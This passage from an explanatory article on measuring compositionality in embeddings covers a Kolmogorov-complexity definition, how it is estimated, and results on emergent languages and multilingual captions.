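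Sarcasm resembles the $ab$ example more closely. Let $p$ be +1 for positive words and −1 for negative ones, and let $s$ be −1 if the speaker is sarcastic and +1 otherwise. The intended meaning is then roughly $ps$. In a collection where half of the remarks are sarcastic, the words alone wouldn't correlate with the intended meaning. Labelling the sarcasm wouldn't be enough for the additive model, which needs a column for the product $ps$.

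### A broader definition of compositionality

Exceptions like these make it hard to say whether a whole language or model is compositional. English has thousands of idioms, but most phrases get their meaning from their words. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) treats compositionality as a matter of degree and measures it by how short a description of the embeddings can be.

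The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity. $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when given $y$. Let $Z$ be the table of embeddings and $W$ a description of each item in discrete symbols, like a sentence. The compositionality of $Z$ is

$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)}=\frac{K(p_w)+K(W\mid p_w)+K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}{K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)} .$$

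Here $p_w$ is a probability distribution over descriptions, which lets common ones be encoded in fewer bits. The rule $f$ turns a description into an embedding, and $K(Z\mid W,f)$ is the number of bits needed to correct its errors. The ratio is high if the embeddings can express many different things and a short rule still produces them from their parts.

For the thousand artificial sentences, an additive rule needs 30 vectors, one for each subject, verb and object, while a rule that treats every sentence as a special case needs 1,000. If five of the sentences were idioms, the additive rule would need about five extra entries, which would hardly change the ratio. The definition also allows rules other than addition. Multiplying two vectors takes few extra bits to describe, so embeddings built by multiplication could be highly compositional and still fail the additive test.

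It also penalises the two extremes that can make a reconstruction look good by reducing its errors to zero. If every embedding is the same, $K(Z)$ is tiny. If there is one column per combination of attributes, the rule is as long as the table it reproduces.

$W$ is whatever set of symbols gives the shortest total description, rather than a set people supply, so the parts belong to the embeddings themselves. This is the most important point for the problem of badly chosen attributes. A second version of the definition fixes $W$ in advance, for example as English sentences. Guo and colleagues say their method tests the linear, additive case of the theory. Their attribute matrix serves as a fixed $W$, and a missing attribute would lengthen the part of the description that corrects errors.

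However, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated $C(Z)$ only for artificial data whose rules they already knew. It behaved as expected on that data. For example, it fell when the vectors belonged to groups of words instead of single words. For other data, they estimated the version with a fixed $W$. They trained a network to predict each embedding from its description, using only the items before it, and added up the prediction errors. This resembles a held-out test because the network is never trained on an embedding before predicting it.

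They applied this to languages that pairs of programs had developed to describe objects to each other. Under ordinary training the score was 1, the lowest possible, which means the messages were arbitrary labels for the objects. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the programs and trained them on the previous generation's messages, probably because simple languages are easier to relearn.

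Captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese got similar scores, with Japanese slightly ahead. This is weak evidence about the languages, because the non-English captions were machine translations from English, the embeddings came from a single multilingual model, and the comparison assumed that all five languages are equally expressive.

A follow-up by Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, does without descriptions altogether. It takes an object such as a text, an image or a computer program, divides it into parts, and finds the best compressed model of the whole and of each part. It then measures

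$$K(m_x\mid m_{x_a},m_{x_b}),$$

the information needed to describe the model of the whole, $m_x$, when the models of the two parts are already known. If two pieces of code each contain the same long block once, neither piece gets shorter by turning the block into a reusable function, but the combined program does. The function is new structure that appears only when the pieces are together. Two unrelated programs side by side have no such structure, and neither do two programs that simply use the same functions.

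The paper argues that methods with prescribed parts are useful when people know the parts and how they combine, but that they measure compositionality only relative to those choices. This applies to CCA and additive reconstruction, but it is a weaker objection when the user wants to test for particular attributes. A company that wants to know whether its embeddings reveal age has to start from age labels, and the parts that give the shortest description may not correspond to any attribute it can name.
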